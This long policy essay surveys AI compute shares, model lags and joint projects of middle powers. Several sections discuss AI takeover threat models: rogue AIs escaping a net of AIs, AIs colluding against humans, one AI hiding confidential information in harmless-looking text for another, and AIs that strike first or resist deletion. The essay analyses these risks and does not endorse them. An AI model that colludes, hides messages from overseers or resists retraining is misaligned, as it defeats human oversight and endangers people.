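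The situation is very different for companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
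| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI used about 28% of the five companies' total compute, and the other four together used two and a half times as much as OpenAI. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most. No developer was close to outweighing the others combined by compute alone. However, all five are American, so if the US government took control of them, it would be dominant even though the companies are roughly matched.

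Chip owners also have influence. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures include chips wherever they are located, but leave out smuggled ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from these five firms, which could in principle slow them down. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI has also found, although their share may become much larger within a few years. A developer could therefore gain a lot of compute by bidding for chips now used for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

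These shares can change quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old. A country that bought half of one year's chips would soon own a large part of the world's total, and one that could buy none for a year would lose more than half of its share.

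China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms also earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have much less to reinvest. Smuggling helps China make up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute.

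### How far behind the other models are

The lead in models is much smaller than the lead in compute. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

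Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap is 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in some areas that matter in a conflict, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

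A country with a tenth of the compute is only about seven months behind, which suggests that copying is still very effective. The lead may still be large, because progress may be speeding up and these comparisons only cover models that companies have released.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the two companies have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. One of these models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer think their companies' strongest models can be safely released, and some people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

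The measured lag between developers leaves out unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, a rival that is seven months behind the released version is a year behind the company. The rival may have unreleased models of its own, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Keeping a model internal also stops outsiders from training on its answers, which is the easiest way to copy it. They would have to steal the model or learn how its makers built it. A coalition that judges the leader by its products would notice a decisive lead late or not at all.

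### Signs that progress is speeding up

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made OpenAI's record of pretraining loss public in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

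*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this model is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best released model, which is consistent with what the companies' employees told Mills.

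A less dramatic explanation for the break comes from gw (2026), who pointed out in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If gw is right, the curve should flatten after one large jump, once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is now speeding up the research, the fast decline should continue. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

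Pretraining loss also leaves out a lot of progress. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because OpenAI made most of its progress in those years in later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Differences in data and in how models split up text change the scores, so outsiders can't simply compare the two curves to see which company is ahead, but they can use each curve to see whether that company is speeding up.

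### Closing the channels of diffusion

Davidson's condition that a leader must try hard to block copying is already partly met. American controls limit which chips China can buy, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. But these barriers have large gaps, including the smuggling and, as Epoch AI notes, American rules that generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centres outside China.

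Countries without a large AI industry have the most to lose if copying becomes harder. The strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep it. But if China stopped publishing new ones while American companies kept their best systems internal, a coalition of middle powers would soon be relying on old models and have to train its own.

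## Combining many AI systems against a stronger one

A coalition whose models are months behind the leader's may still be able to run more AI systems than the leader can. Several writers have proposed using this advantage in numbers, mostly against a rogue AI that breaks away from a group of roughly equal systems. A state or company that was ahead from the start is a harder opponent because it never had to join the group.

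### The net of AIs

Turchin and colleagues begin with an "open net", in which many teams building AI exchange ideas, data and results, so that none gets far ahead and several reach self-improving AI at about the same time. In 2019 they thought there were already enough teams for this, probably around a hundred, though about ten companies did most of the research.

The systems these teams build then form their own network. Each member contributes its intelligence and lets the others monitor it, and they settle disputes by negotiation. Their final goals differ, which Turchin and colleagues see as protection against mistakes, because if one AI has badly chosen goals, others may still look after what people value.

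The net also relies on openness to detect rogues. A team that hides its results stands out, and even sudden silence is a clue. If an AI leaves the net to improve itself without limit, the remaining members are together still more intelligent than it "for some time". They use that time to keep it away from whatever would let it grow fastest, such as spare hardware and control of the internet, while AI police move to stop it. The three authors compare this to the immune system, which has several layers of defence against cancerous cells.

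The same openness helps the rogue. It can read everyone else's work and keep its own secret, so it starts with all the net's knowledge plus whatever it has discovered alone. It may not need to outgrow the others if it can quickly kill everybody with an engineered virus or a giant nuclear bomb. Turchin and colleagues also cite a model of AI races by Bostrom and others, in which the risk is lower when there are fewer teams and when they don't know one another's capabilities, whereas an open net has many teams that know nearly everything about one another.

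In late 2026, the leading companies don't share results like this. Weaker developers could share theirs through an open network, but the leader could read whatever they published. To prevent that, they would have to share privately and decide whom to admit.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks named his proposal after Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a ruler to whom people give up the use of force in return for protection. In Hendrycks's version, AIs and people delegate power to a collective that protects its members from anyone who tries to exploit them. He wants engineers to build the technical means for AIs with different goals to cooperate openly, and to do so before those AIs are powerful. The internet's designers left security for later, and decades of patches haven't fully fixed the resulting problems.

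Hendrycks would look for rogues partly with tools that examine the inner workings of AI systems, such as neural networks that inspect other neural networks. He doubts that watching behaviour is enough, because an intelligent agent can behave well while it is weak. Boehm noticed the same pattern in small human societies, where would-be bullies usually restrained themselves for fear of punishment but kept the inclination to bully. A Leviathan could therefore have a long record of peace and still contain members that are waiting for a chance to win. They would act when the Leviathan was no longer stronger than them and so was least able to stop them.

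Hendrycks is least confident about what people would contribute. He doesn't want AIs to run the Leviathan alone, in case they collude, but he admits that people have little to offer advanced AIs. He cites coral reefs as an example of a lasting but unequal partnership. Algae living inside corals give their hosts up to 90% of the organic material they produce, in exchange for shelter and the compounds they need. Designers might create a similar dependence by building AIs that function properly only if people are doing well. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken this dependence, since an AI without it would be more efficient, but he thinks it could still help for a while.

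### The active shield

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, describes a third arrangement. Many parties keep their own means of observation and defence, and they position any machines that can act on the physical world so that the machines keep one another in check. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the chapter on violence, calls this a multipolar active shield. *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI, sums it up as "mutually watching watchers" and extends it to AI systems.

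The second part of the plan is computer security that holds up however intelligent the attacker is. One example is seL4, a small operating-system core that strictly limits what each program can do. The net of AIs has to outthink a rogue AI, but such security would protect even a much weaker coalition. In the earlier calculation, it would raise d, the advantage of defence over attack. It would not protect people from manipulation or data centres from missiles.

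The book models the shield on the United States Constitution. The founders gave officials only the power they needed and set institutions against one another, accepting that this would make government slower. Members of the shield don't have to share goals. They only need to expect others to deal voluntarily and to resist anyone who uses force.

According to the Foresight Institute, this expectation can collapse once one entity is so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. This condition is stricter than Hendrycks's, because the shield could fail while the others together still outweigh the leader. Like Turchin and colleagues, the institute fears pre-emptive strikes, and it adds that a mistaken belief in a coming takeover could be enough to provoke a strike.

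### How well teams of AI agents work

All these schemes assume that the abilities of separate systems add up. Researchers have tested this on a small scale with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. The other three had a coordinator, let the agents debate as equals, or did both.

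The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and test, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows how often single agents succeeded and how much better or worse the teams did in relative terms.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
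|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect depended on whether the task could be split into parallel parts. To analyse a company, one agent could read the news, another could read official filings and a third could study its operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

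Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models they used are now well behind the best. Stronger models will pass that threshold on more tasks, so teams may no longer help with some tasks where they helped in 2025. Single agents will still mostly fail on some harder tasks.

Results from teams that mixed strong and weak models are somewhat encouraging for a coalition with unequal members. When the models debated as equals and then voted, mixed teams did about as well as teams of only strong models, or better. On the web-browsing test, mixed teams scored 53% and strong-only teams 50% with OpenAI's models. The scores were 47% and 37% with Anthropic's models, and 42% and 43% with Google's.

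Large teams spend much of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to the number of reasoning steps a team of n agents needs. A single agent took about seven steps, and the curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. In their tests of team size, an older Google model did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents used instead of how often they succeeded, and found that teams building web applications used the least text per agent with about eight members. These results give no reason to assume that a thousand agents would work well together, at least with these ways of organising them.

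### Voting, talking and shared mistakes

Many studies have made teams look better than they are by comparing five agents with one agent that answers once. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies for this problem. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model that could answer several times or had an equal budget. In results from Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a majority vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%.

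The same work includes a model of how discussion can make a group less accurate. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The group's average accuracy moves towards a/(a + b), whether it starts above or below that level. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the level is 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Discussion is therefore riskier for accurate agents, unless they are much more likely to adopt a right answer than to abandon one.

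Discussion can add information only if the members know different things. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can do no better than guess, but all three together can work it out. A coalition of governments with separate intelligence services could have knowledge divided in this way. Members still have to notice which of their facts matter and pass them on. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence on multiple-choice questions among agents running an open-weight model, the agents got fewer answers right by debating than they would have by guessing at random.

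Voting works badly when the voters make the same mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a lower limit of ρε on the error rate for any number of voters, where ε is the rate at which each system fails and ρ is the fraction of those failures shared by all of them. Suppose a coalition's models each fail on 20% of problems and all of them share half of these failures. The coalition's error rate cannot fall below 10% however many copies it runs, so a leader with a single model that fails 8% of the time is still more accurate. If the models share only a quarter of their failures, the limit is 5%, and a large enough coalition can do better than the leader.

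Combining models from different developers therefore helps. But developers behind the leader often train on the outputs of the same leading models, so their models may inherit the same errors. This copying brings each model closer to the leader in capability but makes the models less useful in combination.

Other recent results disagree about how well teams do on an equal computing budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. Tran and Kiela attribute this to information being lost whenever one agent summarises its work for another. They predicted that teams would become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team uses more computing power.

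*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-tuned teams used computing power more efficiently than single-model methods. The best design had several models propose answers and others combine them. The paper also found that a larger model can be better and cheaper than using extra computation with smaller ones, which is a problem for a coalition that hopes to make up for weaker models by using more of them.

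Teams of AI systems can sometimes handle long tasks well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites researchers who completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate agent. Success seems to depend on whether people can divide the task into pieces that need little knowledge of the rest.

### What the tests leave out

In all of these experiments, the agents in a team belonged to one experimenter, had no reason to distrust one another, and faced no opponent who wanted to mislead them or switch them off. A real coalition would have to assume that the leader was reading some of its messages and trying to turn its members against it. Having many members could let a coalition keep working when some fail, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agent teams to networks of computers, which can use spare members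 in this way. A leader that relies on one model has no spare if somebody finds a serious flaw in that model.

Equal budgets are right for testing whether teamwork itself helps, but a coalition would form because it hoped to have more computing power than the leader, so it could accept a good deal of waste. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with a coordinator had about a third as many successes per unit of text as single agents. A coalition that was this inefficient would need about three times the leader's resources to match it, or 75% of the combined total.

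That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the leader can run teams too. It would use teams for tasks that divide well and a single agent for the rest. Its teams would also waste effort, so the coalition is at a disadvantage only to the extent that separate governments and companies coordinate worse than AI copies run by one owner.

In a conflict, thousands of agents could divide up some of the work, such as searching different programs for security flaws or guarding different networks, without much discussion. Planning a campaign, or following an intruder from one member's network to the next, depends more on getting each step right and on shared knowledge. The experiments therefore suggest that having more agents would help a coalition more with routine defence than with strategy. Nobody has tested this against an intelligent opponent with better models.

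### Whether the AI members would stay on the coalition's side

A coalition with enough AI systems to counter a stronger one could still lose control of them. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They don't expect several such AIs to protect people by balancing one another, because powerful AIs could make a deal among themselves that leaves humans out.

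*cooperation with and between agis* (2022) explains how Yudkowsky thinks such a deal would work. The AIs read one another's code to check what the others will do. They negotiate terms that give each at least as much of what it values as it could expect from fighting, and adopt a single set of goals that combines their own. For example, if two AIs have equal chances in a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect 40% from fighting and 50% from an equal merger. People would make poor partners in such a deal because they can't show their code.

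The essay gives reasons to doubt that AIs could easily merge their values or verify each other's code. An AI may have no precise list of values to merge with another's, and it can't be sure that the code it sees is the code the other one runs. Today's models are huge collections of numbers that even their makers only partly understand, so an AI could have another's code and still not know its goals.

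Differences between the AIs could make a deal harder still. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, recommends having many AI designs that think in very different ways. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. AIs trained by rival companies for rival governments might have the same trouble coordinating. Copies of one model would not, so a coalition that gets all its AI from one supplier has the least protection against collusion.

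However, the coalition needs its AIs to coordinate against the leader. If their differences stop them from plotting against people, the same differences may stop them from overpowering a rogue AI. The proposals avoid this problem only if AIs can work together when people can follow what they're doing, but can't easily do so otherwise.

Research so far gives some reason to doubt that. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI hid confidential information in harmless-looking text and another AI understood it. The institute also cites theoretical work by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate where self-interested agents normally would not. Both results concern what AIs can do, and neither shows whether AIs from different makers would want to collude against people or how often they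 would succeed.

*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such an AI would have little interest in a pact that excluded people. But if designers could reliably make AIs this way, a coalition would have much less need to play AIs off against one another.

### Bargains between people and AIs

People who can't rely on the AIs' goals might still offer the AIs a deal. Goldstein examines this option with a standard model of war, in which two sides dispute resources worth 1. The AIs would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to the AIs and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. These add up to only 1 − d, so some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war.

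With p at 50% and d at 20%, each side expects 0.4 from a war and should accept any share above that. The deal can fail if the sides disagree about their chances. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no division of the pot can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Each side may also bluff.

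Even when both sides know the odds, growing AI power makes promises hard to believe. In a simple example with two periods, each period has resources worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps what survives in both. War destroys 10% of the resources. The AIs have a 20% chance of winning now and a 95% chance later. If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total.

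The AIs can offer people the whole pot in the first period. In the second, the AIs could get 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 by fighting, so they won't accept less, whatever they promised before. That leaves people at most 0.145, so the best deal is worth 1 + 0.145 = 1.145 to them, which is less than they expect from war. The AIs might intend to keep a more generous promise, but people can't hold them to it. Knowing this, the AIs have a reason to attack first.

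Goldstein's main remedy is capping the growth of AI capabilities. In the example, if a cap keeps the AIs' later chance of winning at 50%, people can get up to 0.55 in the second period and 1.55 in total, so peace is again better than war. Any cap that keeps that chance below about 62% would work. But an AI with almost any goal would benefit from becoming more capable. A deal about how much AIs may improve themselves, or whether people keep an off-switch, would also affect who is stronger later.

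The model applies to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. If AIs had a 99% chance of winning a conflict and would lose only 1% of the resources in it, people could get at most 2% of the resources by bargaining. AIs far stronger than humanity would have almost no reason to bargain.

A coalition faces this problem with its own members as well as with a rogue. Its AI police would have to grow stronger as the threat did, and people would rely on them more and more. Goldstein describes steps by which AIs could form their own government. They might begin with strikes, then pool money for shared projects, pay for police to protect them from rogue AIs and people, and finally collect taxes by force. The police in the net of AIs would have much the same job at first.

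People's promises to AIs are also hard to believe, as long as people can delete or retrain an AI after it has helped them. Goldstein, who has written about this with the legal scholar Peter Salib, proposes giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade would make peace more valuable to both sides. He also suggests giving AIs political rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with a new AI government, or creating a separate democratic state for AIs.

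Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive and spread. Property rights would give AIs their own reason to fight on a coalition's side, since they would lose what they own if a rogue took over. But they could also save and invest their earnings and become more powerful, which would bring back the problem of promises that nobody can enforce.

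## Joint AI projects of states and companies

A coalition needs AI systems to run against a leader's, and few of its members could afford to build them alone. Pooling resources saves the most on training, because a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or ten do. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training and then each run as many copies of the model as they need.

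In a longer version of this proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that middle powers could build competitive models if they combined their computing power, researchers and data. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes emigrants who now work for American companies, whom a joint project could try to bring home. Most training data is already public, and members could share the cost of the expensive part, which experts write or label. With federated learning, each country's computing centre could also train a shared model on its own data without sending the data abroad.

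### Networks of separate labs

Turchin and colleagues described an open net, the loosest way to pool research, in which teams share their results but keep their own staff and computers, so the net needs no common budget. They also considered a stricter form, a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect AI developers and require them to be open, and in return give them one another's recent results. Turchin and colleagues doubted that governments would let such an agency use force against AI labs unless a spectacular accident happened first.

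An open net pools knowledge but not chips or money, so it can't fund a training run that no member could afford alone. This limit mattered less when Turchin and colleagues wrote in 2019. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at $480 million in 2025 and assume it grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a leading run in 2019 would have cost about $2.5 million, which many teams could have paid.

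In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a more organised network, in which a group of democracies would support several non-profit labs with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money, but none would run the labs. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and possibly pool computing power. The labs would share their progress with one another but keep much of it from the public, because a rogue AI could otherwise read about new defences and design attacks around them. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

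Bengio would exclude companies because investors would press a lab to keep its discoveries to itself and to win customers, and safer AI can be harder to sell. An AI that can't act on its own, for example, is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A single government might use the work against foreign rivals or domestic opponents, so he wants several governments to negotiate the funding together. He also wants many labs, so that if a member country stops being a democracy, or a lab accidentally creates a rogue AI, the others will have comparable AI with which to resist.

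This protection depends on the labs' AI being at least as advanced as the rogue AI. Bengio expected rogue AIs to come from the latest published research, so labs with secret advances could stay ahead. In late 2026, the most advanced work is unpublished and belongs to companies outside any such network, so a rogue AI from one of them would face weaker opponents. Labs that share all their methods will also tend to make the same mistakes.

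Bengio has since co-authored the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for a project with wider aims, which promises members economic competitiveness and stronger armed forces as well as responsible AI. These aims invite the national pressure he had warned about, though they don't strictly break his rule against seeking dominance. A month later, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argued that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good. A lab that gives its members privileged access to its models would be at most a step in that direction.

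### Laboratories on the model of CERN or Airbus

Abecassis and colleagues want a few large shared sites, because leading research needs many good people in one place. One precedent they draw on is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states pay in proportion to their national income. Members of an AI project could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their rights to use the resulting AI models would grow with their contributions. CERN publishes its research, but leading AI companies rely on trade secrets, so the members would have to agree on who may use jointly developed methods and who must keep them secret.

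Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is a better model for a project that has to deliver a product. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build shared data and cloud infrastructure. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, little capital, and no product that any one party had to deliver. After years of work, it had produced no competitor to the American cloud companies. For a joint AI effort, Brookings recommends giving members access in return for contributions, deciding major allocations by supermajority so that no single member can block them, and leaving technical decisions to professionals.

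Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has estimated the cost of such a project. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes a lab that governments would mostly fund and own but experienced researchers would run like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to explain the project to politicians and warn the researchers about political limits. Members could not withdraw their money early. National security agencies would protect the lab, and if it succeeded, governments could sell part of it to private investors.

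Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Researchers and other staff | $65 billion |
| Taking over existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres are ready | $25 billion |
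| Electricity and power grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

He describes these as educated guesses and says the chip figures could be well off. Abecassis and colleagues project far lower costs, with a leading training run in 2028 at $6.6 billion and its computing cluster at $20.6 billion. These projections may be too low, since they put a leading run in 2026 at $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted $5–10 billion.

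Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The lower one covers one cluster and one final training run. Leicht also counts the experiments before that run, the AI agents that do much of the research, the staff, and the cost of keeping up for four years. If the lower projections are right, a consortium with $30 billion could train one very good model but would have little left for the next.

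### What a consortium could spend

Private investors put nearly $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Brookings. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

The European Union's main response is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. Governments and the EU offer up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The European Commission opened the tender in July 2026, and Brookings expects the first centres to start operating around mid-2028. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. Seven centres with 100,000 chips each would together have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan.

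Europe's new joint lab is much smaller. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission, as the French presidency announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The non-profit lab will combine public computing time with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should open in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over €1 billion. Leicht budgets more than twice that amount for recruiting seven founders.

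Nineteen EU states plan a joint industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion, as Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. France's Mistral, which leads model development in Europe, raised €3 billion in September 2026, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. In December, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies promised to speed up AI development in Europe, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

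The table compares these sums with $700 billion, at about $1.17 to the euro.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the five US companies' capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | €1 billion | 0.2% |
| Mistral's funding round | €3 billion | 0.5% |
| Industrial project of 19 EU states | €10 billion | 1.7% |
| Gigafactories | €30 billion | 5% |
| One year of Leicht's project | $125 billion | 18% |

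The European budgets cover several years, while the American figure is for one. If Europe spent all four budgets over four years, that would be about $13 billion a year, less than 2% of what the five companies spend. A plausible consortium could therefore reach between 2% and 18% of American spending, and would be near the bottom of that range unless governments became far more ambitious.

The comparison is less one-sided if the leader is a single company. The five companies spend an average of about $140 billion each, so Leicht's project would nearly match one of them, while the European budgets would reach 9% of that average. A research project also needs less computing power than these companies, because it has few customers to serve at first. But if the US government took control of all five, Leicht's project would account for only 15% of the combined spending of the project and the companies.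 That is less than half of the one-third share that a coalition needs to hold out even when defence is twice as effective as attack.

Governments could raise more money for a joint project by buying its products. Brookings notes that public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that to the project's products, it would have €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories, and could borrow against those orders. EU members would not have to agree unanimously on a larger common budget. However, the buyers would have to accept products that might be worse than American ones, and international rules limit how far they can favour their own suppliers.

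### Better ideas and borrowed chips

Abecassis and colleagues don't think a consortium has to match the leader's spending. They want it to bet on new methods, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the leading models for less money. Leicht considers new methods a long shot, because a leading company with more chips and researchers would probably find them first. Even if the consortium found one first, the leader could apply it with more computing power after learning of it, so the consortium would need to keep the method secret long enough to build its own lead.

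A consortium would also depend on the United States for its chips. Noetra, a Japanese initiative with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Renting computing power abroad would be even riskier, since the owner might copy data and algorithms or cut off access. Leicht expects that the project would also rely at first on American AI agents for programming, although Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models to develop rivals. He proposes that members counter this dependence by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need.

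The United States might also object to the consortium itself. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to governments that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. Reuters reported on the draft but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. The draft may be aimed at a Chinese organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a joint project of middle powers.

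### The case for aiming lower

Middle powers could leave building the most expensive models to others. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting the best AI to their own governments and economies. Brookings sees the best opportunity in robots and industrial machinery, where American companies are less established and Europe, Japan and South Korea have factories, engineers and decades of operating data. Noetra is building models for such machines and aims to have one for robots around fiscal year 2030.

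China is a strong competitor here and accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price. It recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other regulated settings, where the authorities may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

For general-purpose AI, these countries could adapt open-weight models made elsewhere or train their own models some months behind the best. They could copy what has already worked, as Chinese developers do. South Korea produced eight models in 2025 that Epoch AI considers notable, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States.

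Abecassis and colleagues doubt that relying on open models would work for long. Licences can forbid important uses; Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military ones. Governments may stop companies from releasing open models once the models become dangerous enough. A leading developer can also reinvest its earnings, while businesses that use weaker models lose some efficiency.

Leicht adds that followers face a dilemma. If the United States withholds its best AI, a follower can no longer see what it is trying to copy, and having the second-best AI is of little use. If the United States keeps selling its best AI, importing it is cheaper than building a worse version.

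But access can also be interrupted temporarily. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or ministry that relied on them could have switched to a domestic model several months older. Even Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends having some models below the frontier alongside import deals with several suppliers. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to *The Moonshot*, the blogger guywj warns that the proposal's all-or-nothing price could become an argument for doing nothing.

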